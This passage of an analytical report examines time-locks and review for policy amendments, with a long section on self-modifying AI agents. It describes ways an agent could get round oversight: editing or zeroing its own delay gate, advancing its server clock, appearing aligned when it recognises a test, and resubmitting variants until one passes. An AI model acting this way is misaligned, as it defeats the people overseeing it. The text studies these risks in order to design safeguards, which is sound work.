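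Other studies have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments, on average, than those written by people, and were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues, who studied leading open-source AI projects, found fewer human review comments per line of code as output grew. These findings are compatible because a long pull request can draw more comments than a short one and still get less attention per line.

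Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Policy amendments may be easier to review than code, since a refund rule is much shorter than a typical program. But AI can draft hundreds of rules a day, and a one-line change can have large effects. A company that uses its software team's review process for policy amendments should expect those reviewers to be overloaded too.

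### Whether reviewers pay attention

A reviewer may open every change without thinking about it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, is a particular risk when a change comes with a favourable test report and a fluent AI-written summary.

Some evidence suggests that a forced wait can reduce this bias. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made decisions with advice from an AI system. In one condition, whenever their trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. In that condition, people over-relied on the AI less often and their final decisions were more accurate.

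In another condition, people with low trust saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. This did not make them less likely to reject good advice. The pause that helped came when people already had the advice and were inclined to accept it.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared several ways of making people think for themselves. One group waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, because the researchers expected people to form their own answer in the meantime. Another group had to give an answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion.

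*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) summarises research in which people relied less excessively on an AI's advice when they gave their own answer before seeing it. It also cites an experiment in which answering first took people no longer than seeing the advice first. These findings suggest that people may benefit from committing to an answer even when they don't spend longer on it. In another experiment it cites, people spent extra time on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right, though the wrong cases may have been harder.

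None of these experiments involved people who review policy changes. Participants waited seconds with the question in front of them, which kept their attention on that one decision. A reviewer with a 72-hour delay spends most of it on other work and may open the change ten minutes before the delay ends.

The experiments suggest a low-effort addition to a time-lock. Before reviewers see the test report or the AI's summary, they could write down which cases they expect the amendment to affect. If a reviewer expects a new refund rule to change only card payments, but the decision diff includes bank transfers, she can investigate why.

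Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Recording each reviewer's name next to the pass would be a start, though signing off can also become routine.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger test, the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the developer must pause any release that depends on it until somebody can. The auditor looks for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, because they could have studied it just before the audit.

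An auditor could test whether reviewers understand the policy amendments they pass by asking them why they accepted one the previous week. This would check understanding directly, which neither a timer nor a signature does. If the reviewers had failed to understand a quarter of the changes they passed, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. If they had failed to understand only 5 per cent, the same chance would require 90 audits. The proposal is untested, and the auditors would need the same technical knowledge as the reviewers.

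### Who can cancel, and whether they will

A reviewer who finds a fault needs the power to stop the change. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examined who has this power in 48 large DAOs. In 38 of them, somebody can cancel a proposal after it is submitted. Sometimes only the proposer can do so, which gives little protection if the proposer is malicious.

Of the 48 DAOs, 24 vote on the blockchain itself, and 11 of those give a veto to a named authority, typically a group of people who must sign together. The other 24 vote off the blockchain and rely on trusted people to carry out the result, who can stop a proposal by refusing to act. Fifteen of the 48 have nobody in a supervisory role who could stop a malicious proposal.

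The study also looked at ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough voting tokens to push through a harmful proposal. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify the vote. The study mentions a vetoer in only one of the five that succeeded, the attack on Yuan Finance, and that vetoer did not cancel the proposal. Ten attacks are too few for a reliable rate, and the DAOs differed in other ways. Still, the pattern supports both parts of the fourth premise, that the canceller must have the power to stop a change and must use it.

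Compound had no vetoer to stop a proposal that many members opposed. It passed in July 2024 by fewer than 50,000 votes, after two similar proposals had failed. Each attempt drew fewer opposing votes than the one before, probably because members expected the third to fail as well. Compound then appointed a vetoer. A company's reviewers could tire in the same way if a team keeps resubmitting a rejected amendment, so each resubmission should show exactly what has changed since the last version.

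But a veto also concentrates power. At Venus, another DAO, a majority of votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury. The vetoer cancelled the proposal, which protected the treasury but overruled the majority. (Ma and colleagues list this attack as a success, so the accounts of its outcome conflict.) The vetoer could have blocked a good proposal in the same way. The study concludes that a vetoer makes a DAO safer and less decentralised.

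Concentration of power matters less inside a company, where a few managers already control the rules. The harder problem there is keeping the canceller independent. If the head of product wants an amendment live by Friday and also decides the canceller's bonus, the canceller has a good reason not to stop it. A company can reduce this pressure by putting the canceller in a separate department and protecting her from penalties for cancelling in good faith. To limit abuse of the veto, it could require written reasons for each cancellation and let a larger group overrule her. That group should include people from outside the team that proposed the change.

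Adding reviewers helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of fault 30 per cent of the time. If three reviewers work independently, all three miss it in 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of cases. If two of them follow the third, all three miss it in 30 per cent of cases. DAO participants told Sharma and colleagues that members often vote alike because of large token holders, trusted opinion leaders and peer pressure. Reviewers at a company could record their judgements before seeing one another's, which would at least prevent the most direct copying.

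### Deterrence and objections from outside

Defenders of time-locks can reply that a delay does some good even when nobody cancels a change. People may not propose a bad change if they know others will have time to examine it. An honest engineer might also test a change more carefully before queuing it, to avoid embarrassment.

The strength of this effect depends on what a dishonest proposer has to lose. Suppose he gains *G* if the change runs and loses *K* if somebody stops it, and let *s* be the chance that somebody does. The attempt is worth making for him only if

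*s* < *G* / (*G* + *K*).

If an employee would gain $100,000 from a corrupt amendment but lose $300,000 in salary and legal costs if caught, a 25 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make the attempt unprofitable. If an anonymous attacker would gain the same amount but lose only $5,000 in fees if caught, the chance has to be about 95 per cent. A delay should therefore deter a company's own staff more easily than anonymous attackers on a blockchain. In both cases the deterrent is the chance of discovery, so a delay deters very little if everyone knows that nobody checks changes during it.

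Direct evidence on deterrence is scarce, because nobody can count the proposals that people decided not to make. The study of 48 DAOs argues that a vetoer would have discouraged the Compound attackers from trying, but it doesn't test this. The attackers kept going after two public defeats, though they faced no vetoer at the time. The experiment by Mosier and others concerns how carefully people check automated systems, not whether they dare to propose something harmful.

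A delay can also give outsiders time to object, as long as they can see the change. A DAO's queue is public, and a customer, rival or journalist may notice something the members missed. Most companies' policy changes are private, so a delay doesn't help outsiders unless the company publishes the queued text. If xAI had published the misinformation line in Grok's prompt a week before using it, the users who found it could have objected before it took effect.

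Publishing queued changes has limits. A security fix can reveal a weakness before the fix takes effect, and the public may not read what is published, as happened at Synthetify. A company could instead show sensitive changes to a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside auditors with internal access. If those auditors could see the queue of policy changes, they could object before a change took effect. They would also need the power to cancel the change, or at least to hold it until someone who could cancel it had answered their objection in writing.

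## AI systems that change their own rules

A time-lock can stop a harmful change only if the change passes through it and the harm comes after the change takes effect. Both conditions usually hold when a person rewords a prompt or raises a limit. They are harder to guarantee when a self-directed system writes the change, because such a system can also change in ways that nobody queues, and it may act on a new idea before the queued version takes effect.

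### Behaviour that shifts under a locked policy

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a long-running AI agent into five layers that can change.

| Layer | What it contains | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Abilities from the model's first, general training | Only through behaviour |
| Post-training alignment | Habits and refusals from later training | Only through behaviour |
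| Self-narrative | Text that tells the agent what it is and how to act | Yes, easily |
| Memory | What the agent has stored from earlier work | Partly |
| Weight modification | Changes to the model's weights during use | Hardly at all |

Rules do not have their own layer. A system prompt is closest to the self-narrative layer because people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. A refund limit in a policy engine is outside the agent.

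A time-lock can cover an agent's prompt and refund limit, but the agent's memory may change with every conversation, and no company could hold each new memory for 72 hours. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $500 and usually refunds $40 for a late parcel. It saves a note after each case, and many notes record that customers were happier with larger refunds. Two months later, it usually refunds $90. Every refund is under the limit, the rule bundle's hash is unchanged, and the decision diff is empty because there is no new bundle to compare. The lock still prevents a refund of $501, but the shop's practice on late parcels has changed without review.

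Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern as

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05),

where *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects the rest of the system, *r* how easily people can reverse a change and *o* how well they can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With illustrative values, the self-narrative scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight modification 0.90. The numbers are guesses, but the ranking is plausible, and it means that a lock on the prompt alone covers the layer that needs it least.

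The shop can take some decisions away from the agent, for example by coding a $50 limit for late parcels. For the rest, it can run the agent, with its current memory, on the same test cases every week. It should compare the results with both last week's and the behaviour it originally approved. If reviewers compare only with last week's results and investigate only changes above 2 per cent, a change of 1 per cent a week could alter up to half of all decisions within a year without raising an alarm.

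### The ratchet problem

Restoring an old rule may not restore the old behaviour, because the agent keeps what it learned while the new rule was in force. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and has tested it with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. The agent's original self-description contained instructions to reason carefully and admit uncertainty, while the edited version contained instructions to be brief and decisive. During training under the edited version, users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to remember.

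The agent then answered five difficult questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. A second model scored how strongly each answer showed the brief, decisive style.

| Self-description | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | From the training phase | 7.0 |
| Original, restored after training | From the training phase | 5.4 |

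The share of the shift that survived the restoration was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This is a small experiment, with five questions, one model family and an AI judge. The mechanism may also be simpler than a "ratchet". The agent's memory still included users' preferences for quick answers, so the agent may just have been following them.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used ten tasks and no AI judge. It measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the original agent's answer. After the restoration, the difference was on average 78 per cent as large as under the edit with memory for GPT-4o mini, and 80 per cent as large for Claude.

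Those percentages are weaker support than they appear, because the memory in this test was 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit. Adding any text to a model's input may move its answers about that far. The experiment had no condition that combined the original description with neutral filler text of the same length, which would have tested this. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't separate the two explanations and has designed a larger study that includes such filler text.

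If the model's weights haven't changed, an operator can undo the shift completely by restoring both the prompt and the memory, because the model then receives the same input as before. This requires a copy of the memory from the moment the new bundle took effect. Labeling each later note with the bundle in force at the time also helps, because it lets the operator remove the suspect notes and keep the useful ones, such as a record of an open complaint. If the agent has trained on its own conversations, the operator needs a saved copy of the weights too.

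The ratchet problem is also a reason to exempt restorations from the time-lock. If an agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, a 72-hour delay on restoring the old rule would let it learn from 6,000 more cases under the faulty one.

### Harm before execution

The effect time of a change is normally at or after its execution, but it can be earlier when the agent wrote the change. Suppose the agent concludes that $90 is a fair refund for a late parcel, queues an amendment making this the standard amount, and saves its reasoning in memory. The next customer with a late parcel may get $90 while the amendment is still Waiting. If a canceller removes the amendment from the queue on the second day, the reasoning stays in the agent's memory.

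One remedy is to have one copy of the agent propose changes and another serve customers, and to keep the proposing copy's notes out of the serving copy's memory. The serving copy then has no information about a change until its new bundle arrives.

Testing a change can also do harm before the change takes effect. A program can evaluate a coded refund rule without paying anybody, but the usual way to test an agent that has rewritten its own software is to run it. If the trial copy can reach the internet or the payment system, a bad edit can do damage during the verification cycle, even if the time-lock works perfectly. The trial copy therefore needs the same isolation as a shadow copy, with no working credentials, before the first test run.

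### A gate the system can't edit

If an agent can edit every file on its server, including the one that contains the 72-hour delay, it can set the delay to zero or delete the code that checks it. An agent told to finish jobs faster might do this because the delay slows its work, even if it has no wish to escape oversight.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that if a self-modifying agent can edit the part of itself that decides which edits to accept, a gate inside that part becomes another thing for the agent to optimise. The agent may follow the gate at first and later approve an edit that removes it. UPCX's lock had the same weakness, since anyone who could upgrade the software could remove the delay.

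Some agents already edit most of their own software. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent as editing its own full codebase. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the modifications in a single program, and both parts can be changed. A time-lock written into either of these programs would not protect the code from the program's own edits, because the program could also edit the lock.

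Wang and colleagues list six ways to protect a gate and say that each has limits. These protections would work roughly as follows for a time-lock.

| Protection | What it could do for a time-lock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable monitor beside the running agent | Block actions under a bundle that the lock hasn't released | Covers only the actions that pass through it |
| External approval system | Hold the only key that can activate a bundle | People may approve without reading |
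| Hardware | Reject software without a valid signature | Hard to correct after a mistake |
| Cryptographic log | Reveal a change that bypassed the queue | Stops nothing by itself |
| Sandbox for proposed edits | Keep trial versions away from the live system | Trials may differ from real use |
| Protected rule about rule changes | Make changes to the lock pass through the lock | Needs something outside the agent to enforce it |

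A company could combine several of these measures, for instance by keeping the lock and its key on a separate server and letting the agent write only to a sandbox. The agent could then change its rules early only by persuading somebody or breaking into another machine.

Wang and colleagues want an edit accepted only if it maintains performance and also leaves the agent "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it and that it applies the correction to new cases. After an edit, an agent might still pass every refund test but start treating corrections as isolated exceptions. Reviewers could test for this during the delay by correcting the edited agent on ten cases and checking whether it improves on ten similar ones.

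The paper illustrates the idea with a toy experiment. One copy of a simple classifier stopped training at a fixed limit, while another trained well past it. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The same small correction then raised accuracy on related cases by 0.50 percentage points in the first copy and 0.44 in the second. The second copy improved 12 per cent less, but the results varied by more than 0.3 points around each average, so the difference could easily be noise.

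The researchers present this only as an illustration. Neither classifier edited its own rules and there was no gate, so the experiment provides no evidence about where to put one. The argument on that question rests on logic that is hard to fault, since a lock can't restrain a system that is free to remove it.

### From proofs to tests

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict gate in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. If *U* is the utility the machine expects by its own measure, it must prove that

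*U*(switch now) > *U*(keep searching).

The right-hand side includes all the better rewrites the machine might find later. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), every rewrite that meets this condition is therefore globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and measure of utility.

The machine may also rewrite its proof searcher, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains. The rule about gates still applies to changes to the proof searcher itself, because the old one must prove that the new one is beneficial before the switch. This protection is only as good as the axioms and the utility measure. If the measure counts fast refunds and ignores fraud, the machine could prove that an awful rewrite is optimal, so people would still want time to object.

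Nobody can produce such proofs for today's AI agents in practice. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that it is hard to model a complex learning system and its environment precisely enough, and then to find a proof about what a change will do. Probability isn't the obstacle, since a formal proof can deal with uncertain events. To prove the effect of a reworded prompt, someone would have to prove how a neural network with billions of weights will respond to customers it hasn't encountered.

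Later designs use tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which produces modified versions of itself. The system scores them on a benchmark and keeps a growing family tree of versions from which later ones can start. Only the software around the underlying language model changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that, with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of software problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks.

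Self-edited software can improve a great deal without any proof. But a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and if developers compare many versions on the same tasks and choose the one with the highest score, that score overstates how good the version is. The AIDE² system guards against this by keeping a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as guiding its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Later generations matter to a reviewer too, because an edit may be harmless by itself and still make the agent more likely to write bad edits later. A decision diff for the first edit won't show that.

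Wang and colleagues note that models can also appear aligned in an evaluation and pursue different aims elsewhere. If the system could recognise the test, a pass during the delay is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

### Errors over many edits

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of edits that bring no improvement. That may be acceptable for one edit, but a self-directed system can propose hundreds. If *n* such edits take the test and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

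1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

An error budget limits this total by making each test stricter than the one before. Wu and colleagues give one version. For a total budget *δ*, the *k*th test may have an error rate of at most

*α<sub>k</sub>* = *δ* / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

If the total error rate is capped at 5 per cent, the first test is allowed to wrongly pass up to 2.5 per cent of useless edits, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These rates never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests are run.

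| Useless edits tested | Chance of accepting at least one, at 5 per cent each | Highest possible chance with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.95% |

The errors can also make up a large share of the edits the system adopts. If only 10 of 100 proposals are real improvements and the ordinary test accepts 8 of them, it will also accept about 4.5 of the 90 useless ones. More than a third of the accepted edits would be mistakes.

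Wu and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say half, that the new version will beat the old one on each fresh case. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. The tester can therefore check the results at any time and accept the new version once the stake reaches 1/*α*.

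The first edit under the budget needs a stake of 40, which takes ten wins in a row. The tenth edit needs 2,200, which takes 19 straight wins, and the hundredth needs 202,000, which takes 31. Real results include losses, so the tests need many more cases than this, but the number needed grows fairly slowly.

In one experiment, a program adjusted its own setting for a numerical calculation over 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposed edits. When the program adopted any edit that looked good on eight test cases, 76.5 per cent of the runs accepted at least one edit that brought no improvement, and every one of those runs also accepted a harmful edit. With the error budget, none did. The final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the error budget required about nine times as many test cases.

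The result supports testing on fresh cases more than the budget. A test with a constant 5 per cent error rate also accepted no bad edits, used fewer cases and ended with a slightly higher success rate. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3 and 4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting edits that made no difference, and the system also missed more real improvements.

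The researchers calculated how much harder small improvements are to accept under the budget. An edit that wins 55 per cent of comparisons and loses 45 per cent, tested on at most 512 cases, has a 29 per cent chance of passing at the constant rate. If it is the tenth edit under the budget, its chance is under 5 per cent.

They also used the approach to train an image classifier. The first proposed change improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in a test of 25,000 comparisons, and the system adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points better during development but very slightly worse in the final test, so the system kept the previous version. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are too few to estimate how often it would be wrong.

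For a time-lock, the budget has to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. Otherwise an agent could submit 100 slightly different versions of a useless edit, and one would probably pass by luck. Restarting the count after each release would cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget out of the agent's reach, which matches the rule about gates. A change to any of them needs its own justification.

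The guarantee covers only the average of the score that somebody chose, so an edit could improve most refund decisions and still cause a disaster once in 10,000 cases. The guarantee also depends on which tasks the tests sample. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes, for its basic comparisons, that the tasks users bring don't depend on the agent. That assumption fails if a more generous refund agent attracts more dishonest customers, and the theory has to treat such cases separately.

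*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a wider problem. Most statistical guarantees assume that the data an agent learns from, the tests used to evaluate it and the parts it builds with come from outside the agent. If an agent produces these itself, the guarantees might still hold, but nobody has proved that they do. Sengupta's design freezes the language model, requires a certificate for each modification and counts the certificates against a fixed error budget.

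On 52 programming tasks, the design raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, with one run per model. But Sengupta left out the gate for edits to the agent's prompt and tools because it took too long to run, so the improvement isn't evidence that this gate works. Of the design's gates, it is the most like a check on policy amendments.

### Agents that make rules together

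Groups of agents can also write rules for themselves. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy in which agents with different owners pass rules as programs on a blockchain. Agents decide budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular tasks. Humans set the "constitutional parameters", such as the minimum number of votes, the size of deposits and the conditions for freezing an agent. Agents can't change the procedures for making rules or how quickly their reputations recover after bad work.

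A proposal needs at least five sponsors. The agents discuss it and rank the alternatives, and at least 60 per cent of them must vote. A program then checks the result against the constitution, including its budget limits. A built-in agent turns the approved text into code from a template. Another check, which is a form of the content condition, then compares every setting with what the agents approved.

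None of these stages includes a fixed waiting period. The system delays a proposal only if it detects a group of agents that vote suspiciously alike and hold a decisive share of the votes. That is a sensible trigger, but a bad proposal with broad support could still take effect as soon as it passed the checks. The constitutional check wouldn't stop such a proposal if its budget and other settings were within bounds. Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with up to 1,000 agents but hadn't yet chosen its main language model, so the effects of AgentCity's design are still unknown.

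Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, ran an experiment in which agents amended their own rules. Six agents, all based on the same language model, played three games. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a simple majority to pass. The agents voted without debate, and the adopted rules took effect immediately and applied for the rest of the game.

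In one game, agents received tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by half before they divided it equally. The researchers scored each group on productivity, survival and lack of conflict, with a maximum of about 0.6. Groups without rules scored 0.336, groups that voted on rules scored 0.376, and groups given rules from a separate computer search scored 0.472. The search had found that agents did better if they each contributed all their tokens and paid to punish those who didn't.

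The ranking changed when the researchers made contributions wasteful, so that the pool shrank by a quarter. Groups with imposed rules, which still required everyone to contribute, scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without rules and 0.536 for groups that voted on their rules. Agents that could amend their rules adapted to the new conditions. Delaying such amendments has a real drawback, because in a 40-turn game, a rule passed at turn 10 would lose a third of its remaining use if it had to wait ten turns.

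In 30 runs across the three games, no group proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. That may be too strong, because the rules adopted by vote included a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, and all the agents shared one model. Still, a company that lets agents write their own working rules has some reason to keep humans in control of the enforcement rules and the time-lock.

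### An outside clock

A time-lock gives reviewers the same amount of time however quickly a change was drafted. An agent may draft in two seconds an amendment that would take a person two days, but with a 72-hour delay, reviewers get 72 hours in both cases. Without the delay, the agent could propose, approve and execute the change before anyone had opened the notification.

A time-lock works only if the agent can't influence the clock. A three-day delay that runs on the agent's own server ends early if the agent can move the server's time forward. A delay measured in the agent's own steps is no better. Ten turns may be a reasonable wait in a game, but an agent that takes one turn a second would finish them in ten seconds.

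The Cardano blockchain times rule changes by a clock that proposers don't control, although its proposers are people rather than AI systems. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* explains that the blockchain divides time into five-day epochs and that approved changes take effect only at the end of an epoch. A proposer can't bring that moment forward by using a faster computer. A company that copied the idea would also need a minimum delay, because a change approved an hour before a fixed date might otherwise wait only an hour.

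A fast agent can still queue more amendments than its reviewers can read, or keep trying variations until one passes the tests. The lock can limit each agent to one waiting bundle of amendments at a time and count every attempt against the error budget.

Delaying every small edit would make self-improvement very slow. Forty edits in sequence, each with a 72-hour wait, would take 120 days. A company can reduce this to a single 72-hour wait by letting the agent make and test all 40 edits in a sandbox, where they affect nobody, and then queuing only the final version. Reviewers would compare that version with the one in force, so they would see the 40 small edits as one large change.
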